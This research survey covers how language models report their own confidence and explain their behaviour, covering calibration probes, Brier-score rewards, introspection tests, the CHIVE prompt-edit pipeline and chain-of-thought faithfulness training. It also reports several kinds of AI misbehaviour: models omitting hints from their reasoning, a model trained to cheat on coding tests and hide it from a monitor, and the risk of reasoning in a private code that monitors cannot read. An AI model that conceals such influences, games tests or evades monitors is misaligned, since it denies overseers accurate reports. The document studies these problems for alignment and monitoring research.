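Miao and Ungar argue that models already contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but don't state it. They had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each problem 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict its success rate from activations at the end of the prompt. The probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model states. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

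Two directions at right angles can still carry related information. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the probes' outputs is

$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

This equals the cosine similarity only if the activation coordinates vary independently and by the same amount. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, two probes that each read one of them will agree perfectly even though the probes are at right angles. Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional subspaces and found them about as far apart as random ones, but this comparison also measures only angles.

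They also report a "reasoning contamination effect". The directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence, with a cosine of up to 0.26, but the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the model also had to solve the problem. The wording of the request is a more plausible cause than reasoning, because the combined prompt asked for the rating first and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

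Their practical result is more convincing. For each question, they used the first probe to estimate the model's success rate, then steered the model by the amount needed to make it state that number. On MATH, the calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The information was therefore available inside the models, but an outside program set the stated number, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to report the information on its own.

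### Teaching models to state a probability

In an early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after each arithmetic answer. The training target was the share of questions of the same type that GPT-3 answered correctly. The model's stated confidence became well calibrated and stayed moderately calibrated on types of question it had not trained on. However, a model can do well on such targets by recognising which types of question are hard, without evaluating its particular answer.

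Later training has often had the opposite effect. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B that Miao and Ungar tested had an average stated confidence of 87.8%, far above the base model's in any of their experiments. Steering could still lower it to 11.4%, so tuning had not removed the direction that controls the number.

### Why scoring only correct answers encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

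$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where $p$ is about 1/365. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive. It also gives the same reward for a correct answer whether the model calls it certain or a wild guess, so it does nothing to keep the stated confidence honest.

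Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one with an 80% chance would expect to gain 0.2.

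Current models follow such thresholds only loosely. In the abstention experiments, GPT-4o declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but it was very cautious. When its token probabilities indicated 80% confidence, it still declined about half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The same instructions had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded them.

Declining to answer also means losing some correct answers, which may be why developers tolerate guessing. Yona and colleagues point out that most leading models rarely decline on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. In their simulation, even a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers to reach a 5% error rate.

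### Rewarding an honest probability

A model can instead answer every question and earn part of its reward for the confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to reason, answer and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best strategy is to state the true probability. To see why, suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is

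$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\bigr]$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is

$$2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p-q)$$

which is positive when $q$ is below $p$ and negative when it is above. The expected reward is therefore highest at $q = p$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. When the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

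Some proper scoring rules would break this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would have an expected score of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. An obviously wrong answer given with zero confidence would score higher, at 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, and an answer with honestly reported confidence never has a lower expected score than a deliberately wrong one.

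A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, compared with 0.37 when trained on correctness alone. A model that always claimed certainty and was right 63% of the time would have an error of 0.37. On mathematics, the error was 0.10 with this reward and 0.26 with correctness alone. Accuracy stayed about the same.

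The reward compares $q$ only with correctness, so the model can use any cue that predicts whether it is right. An internal signal is useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than question type does, because that lowers the average Brier penalty. But the reward can also make stated confidence diverge from the model's own uncertainty. If a model has learned in training that its answers on some subject are right only 30% of the time, stating 30% earns the most reward, even for a misconception it repeats every time. By Yona and colleagues' measure, claiming certainty would be more faithful. Swapping activations before and after this kind of training could show whether the trained model's stated confidence depends on evaluating each answer or on learned associations with the subject.

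## Training and testing models on explaining their own behaviour

If a model's stated confidence only reflects which subjects it tends to get wrong, an outside observer with a record of its errors could estimate its chance of being right just as well. The model's explanations of its own behaviour may likewise be no more than what any capable reader of the transcript would guess. Researchers call a model's advantage over outside observers privileged access. An explanation can be accurate without privileged access, but then a user has no reason to ask the model itself rather than a stronger one.

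### Comparing a model with an outsider

A model trained to predict its own behaviour might get 80% of the predictions right without having privileged access to itself, since the training data describe how it behaves and another model might learn as much from them. To control for this, researchers can train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model still predicts itself better, the data alone can't explain the difference.

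Binder and colleagues used this control in 2024. According to Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, they found that a model could predict its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could. But *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binder's team tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and found no privileged access when the task was to predict the effect of a planted hint.

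Lindsey (2025) tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He added a direction representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so an observer with only the transcript would have no evidence of it. The best models sometimes reported an injection and named the concept, but they usually failed. Naming the concept is only weak evidence of introspection, because adding the direction makes a model more likely to write about the concept whether or not it detects the injection. Even a model that can detect a planted concept might be unable to explain correctly why it gave an ordinary answer.

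### Training models to describe their own internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model, with the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers:

- **Feature descriptions:** what text activates a given direction in the residual stream?
- **Activation patching:** how would the next word change if an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaced the corresponding one in "Paris is the capital of"?
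- **Input ablation:** would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the words "Hint: A", and if so, to what?

For feature descriptions, the explaining model received an SAE feature's direction in place of a token's usual vector and learned to produce the feature's existing label. The table shows how well different models explained Llama-3.1-8B after training. The middle column is a judge model's rating of how closely the descriptions of new features matched their existing labels. The last column is the simulation score for descriptions of whole activations, which the training did not cover. Both are out of 100.

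| Explaining model | Match with existing label | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen or a 70B Llama model, almost nine times its size, did. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, explained the target equally well. The 70B model needed an extra layer to convert the target's vectors to its own format, and it did much better when the researchers first trained that layer to align the two models' activations. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar activations. On this task, then, "privileged access" means being able to read the vector, which a closely related model can also do.

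Similarity does save training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final label-matching score, compared with 35% for Qwen.

The other two tasks used Qwen3-8B as the target. It predicted the exact outcome of patching 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data. The gap was larger on input ablation, at 83.4% to 58.1%. This gap is harder to explain by the format of activations, because the question contained only text. But Qwen could have done well by answering the multiple-choice question again while ignoring the hint, which wouldn't require detecting how the hint had influenced its answer. This method would work less well for Llama, which has different knowledge and would make different mistakes.

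Whatever the mechanism, Qwen needed training to describe its own behaviour accurately. Before training, it got 8.9% of the ablation questions exactly right and predicted that a hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although about half the hints did. Li and colleagues caution that in high-stakes cases people should always check such self-descriptions against more rigorous methods.

### Finding causes that nobody planted

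In hint tests, researchers choose the cause in advance, so a model can pass by learning to look for hints. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to study causes that nobody had planted. It finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests which parts of the prompt cause it.

1. **Sampling.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It answers each one 30 times.
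2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. **Prompt edits.** An Opus agent proposes causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit the target answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the fixed question to every response.
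4. **Verification.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only investigations that average at least 8 out of 10 enter the evaluation.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, `max`, then adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, usually after tracing each step of the code correctly. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Other edits helped to rule out rival explanations:

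| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

Names that suggest the limits of a range evidently mislead Gemma, even when a comment tells it what the parameters do.

The pipeline also finds reasoning that gives the wrong cause for a model's behaviour. A user asked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain-of-thought said the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

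Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. Renaming `max` and `min` changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. They leave out edits with effects between 15 and 50 points so that sampling noise doesn't decide the label. The false claims are plausible because the agent had selected those edits for testing.

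### No benefit from three tools that read activations

If an interpretability tool explains a behaviour, its output should help someone predict what an edit will do. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model the transcript and a claim, and asked it how likely the claim was to be true. The predictor could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE with labelled features. The table gives AUROCs (0.5 is chance) for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

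| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls and without the filters that had removed vague or confounded claims. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool and found no improvement either.

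The likely cause is that the tools describe parts of an explanation without connecting them. For 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a judge model searched the NLA descriptions the predictor had requested for an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for only three claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to only 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of effective edits, but they also appeared for 30% of ineffective ones and added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

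The descriptions did change the predictor's answers, though, sometimes for the worse. In one conversation, Gemma filled in a missing Twitch channel as "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA description mentioned famous streamers, of whom xQc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. Overall, NLA output made the predictor, Opus, more likely to predict no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

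These tools had helped in earlier audits, but mostly with models fine-tuned to hide something. A secret word stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the conversation. In contrast, the cause of Gemma's coding mistake was already in the prompt, and the predictor needed to know that this part of the prompt mattered.

In the same paper, Karvonen and colleagues question the best-known successes of NLAs. They described four behaviours from the original NLA study to older Claude models without mentioning the causes, and asked for five hypotheses about each. The behaviours included the Russian reply to an English prompt and the calculator result that Claude ignored. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, so an investigator might have thought of these causes without an NLA. The test was small, and the people who wrote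 the descriptions knew the answers, but it suggests that identifying the correct hypothesis is harder than coming up with plausible ones.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge limits to the null result. Every behaviour in the test has a cause that a prompt edit can reveal, so anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of using the tool. Tools are most valuable where no such check exists, such as when a model may have recognised a test without saying so, and they could perform differently there. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. It is also unclear whether activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. Finally, the result is about predicting behaviour, and an NLA could describe an activation accurately without helping to predict what the model does.

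The test also excluded steering and activation patching because they come too close to running the experiment. These interventions can trace an influence that the text doesn't mention. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models a story about a moral dispute and suggested that the story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a keyword-assisted search found explicit acknowledgement of it in only 113 of 500 responses. They kept the response fixed, compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the suggestion, and traced much of the difference to activations at the question and at filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. They then used activation patching to check this on the original model. This method shows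 which activations carry the influence, but they had to know about the suggestion before they could look for its effects.

### Training models to admit the influence of hints

Models often leave hints out of their reasoning, so an obvious remedy is to train them on reasoning that mentions the hints. Hase and Potts describe verbalization fine-tuning, a method that Turpin and colleagues developed in 2025. When a monitor has missed a hint's influence, a language model rewrites the reasoning to state that influence, and the original model trains on the rewritten versions.

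A model trained only on examples that report a hint's influence might learn to report it every time, even when there was none. Hase and Potts therefore use a reward that also penalises false reports. They run the model on a question with a hint and again without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the version without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, and training favours the new reasoning over the old. This method allows the model to keep following the hint as long as its reasoning makes this clear.

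They score the result with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

Here TPR is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. A TPR of 40% and an FPR of 10% give a score of 0.6. If a model's explanations always attributed its answers to the hint, TPR and FPR would both be 1 and the score would be zero.

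Training raised this score by about 35 points. In a direct comparison, the method gained 27 points, versus 5 for verbalization fine-tuning. The score also improved on kinds of hints not used in training, but not on hints that argued against an option instead of for one.

The training also did little for ordinary questions. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least", and kept those where the simulator's own answer differed from the model's. The simulator could then succeed only by learning something from the reasoning. Training improved its accuracy on these questions by only 2 points. The two gains are on different measures, but the contrast suggests that the model mostly learned when to mention a hint, and that learning to explain the rest of its reasoning is harder.

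### Training on the effects of prompt edits

CHIVE's experiments provide more varied training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts, followed by a claim about a prompt edit, and trained them to answer yes or no. They did this with Qwen3-8B, which Opus had investigated, and with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which had investigated itself. The larger model's improvement therefore can't come from copying a stronger model.

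Both models got better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although neither was trained on data built around planted hints. The table shows how often they reported a change when there was one and when there was not.

| Model and hint | Yes when the hint mattered, before → after | Yes when it did not, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
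| Qwen3-8B, MMLU cues | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU cues | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to nearly every question, but it learned to distinguish the cases where it had been influenced from those where it had not. The large model still rarely reported any influence after training, and it missed 89% of the cases where the user's opinion had swayed its answer.

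On new CHIVE claims, including some from a different source of conversations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. Such self-prediction is useful, but matching an outside model is not evidence of privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues also found no privileged access when they tested for it directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, then both on the same claims about Llama. In each case, the other model did as well as the one the claims were about.

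Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage with the same two models. Privileged access may be fragile, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest, or it may emerge only after a model has learned a lot about its general tendencies, which takes more data when the behaviours are varied. The difference between the tasks could also matter. A model can work out which letter it would choose without a hint almost as easily as it can answer the question. Working out how often it would misdescribe a function in a long response to an edited prompt is much harder, so being the same model may help less.

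Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well than training them to make yes-or-no predictions, which aren't explanations. The large model's explanations became more accurate about whether a hint had affected its answer (from 59% to 68%), but the small model's did not improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators predict behaviour but misled strong ones. The models had learned to name specific edits confidently, but were often wrong about their effects.

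### Consistency as a training target

Hint admission, calibrated confidence and self-prediction all require a model's statements about itself to agree with what it does on other inputs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for such agreement directly. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can't register a contradiction between two of them. They propose adding an objective that scores a group of responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to related inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

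$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\bigr]$$

In the simplest case, the score $\phi$ is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. For self-explanation, one response is a description, such as "I would refuse the first request but not the second", and the others are the model's actual responses to those requests. Computing the score often requires no outside information, because the description can be checked against the model's own behaviour.

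Training on this objective may correct the model's description of its behaviour, or it may change the behaviour to fit the description. Pres and colleagues consider both useful, because a model that describes good conduct could learn to behave that way. They would keep the ordinary training objective alongside the new one to avoid trivial solutions. Otherwise, a model could satisfy the new objective perfectly by answering B to every question and saying so. Consistency between outputs also meets only the behavioural standard of faithfulness.

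### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Bakker and Anwar apply a related idea to the chain-of-thought, without asking the model to describe itself. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ reasoning texts $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and an output after each. The reward for a text $z_i$ depends on how much more probable it makes its own output $o_i$ than the texts do on average:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

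where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to output $o_i$ after the text $z_k$, and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other texts. The average is 0.35, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If the output were equally likely after all four texts, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about which output was coming.

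A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. Bakker and Anwar discourage this by penalising changes in the outputs that follow a given text, so the text roughly keeps its earlier meaning. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative texts.

One experiment started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. Extra training reduced cheating from 86.3% to 26.6% of attempts. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before this training and 37.4% of the remaining cheating after it, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest attempts. Without the penalty, it caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Most of the improvement in behaviour came from the model writing different reasoning that led to correct code, so the training did not simply expose what the model had been doing before.

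For models with nothing to repair, there is only weak evidence that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. On a set of moral questions, the share of texts with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, with widely overlapping margins of error. The texts also nearly doubled in length, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage.

The reward is also limited because it measures how much information the model can get from the reasoning, not how much a reader can. An earlier paper by the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), shows that this information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. If a model reasoned in a code only it could read, its reasoning would still score as highly informative, but a monitor could not understand it.
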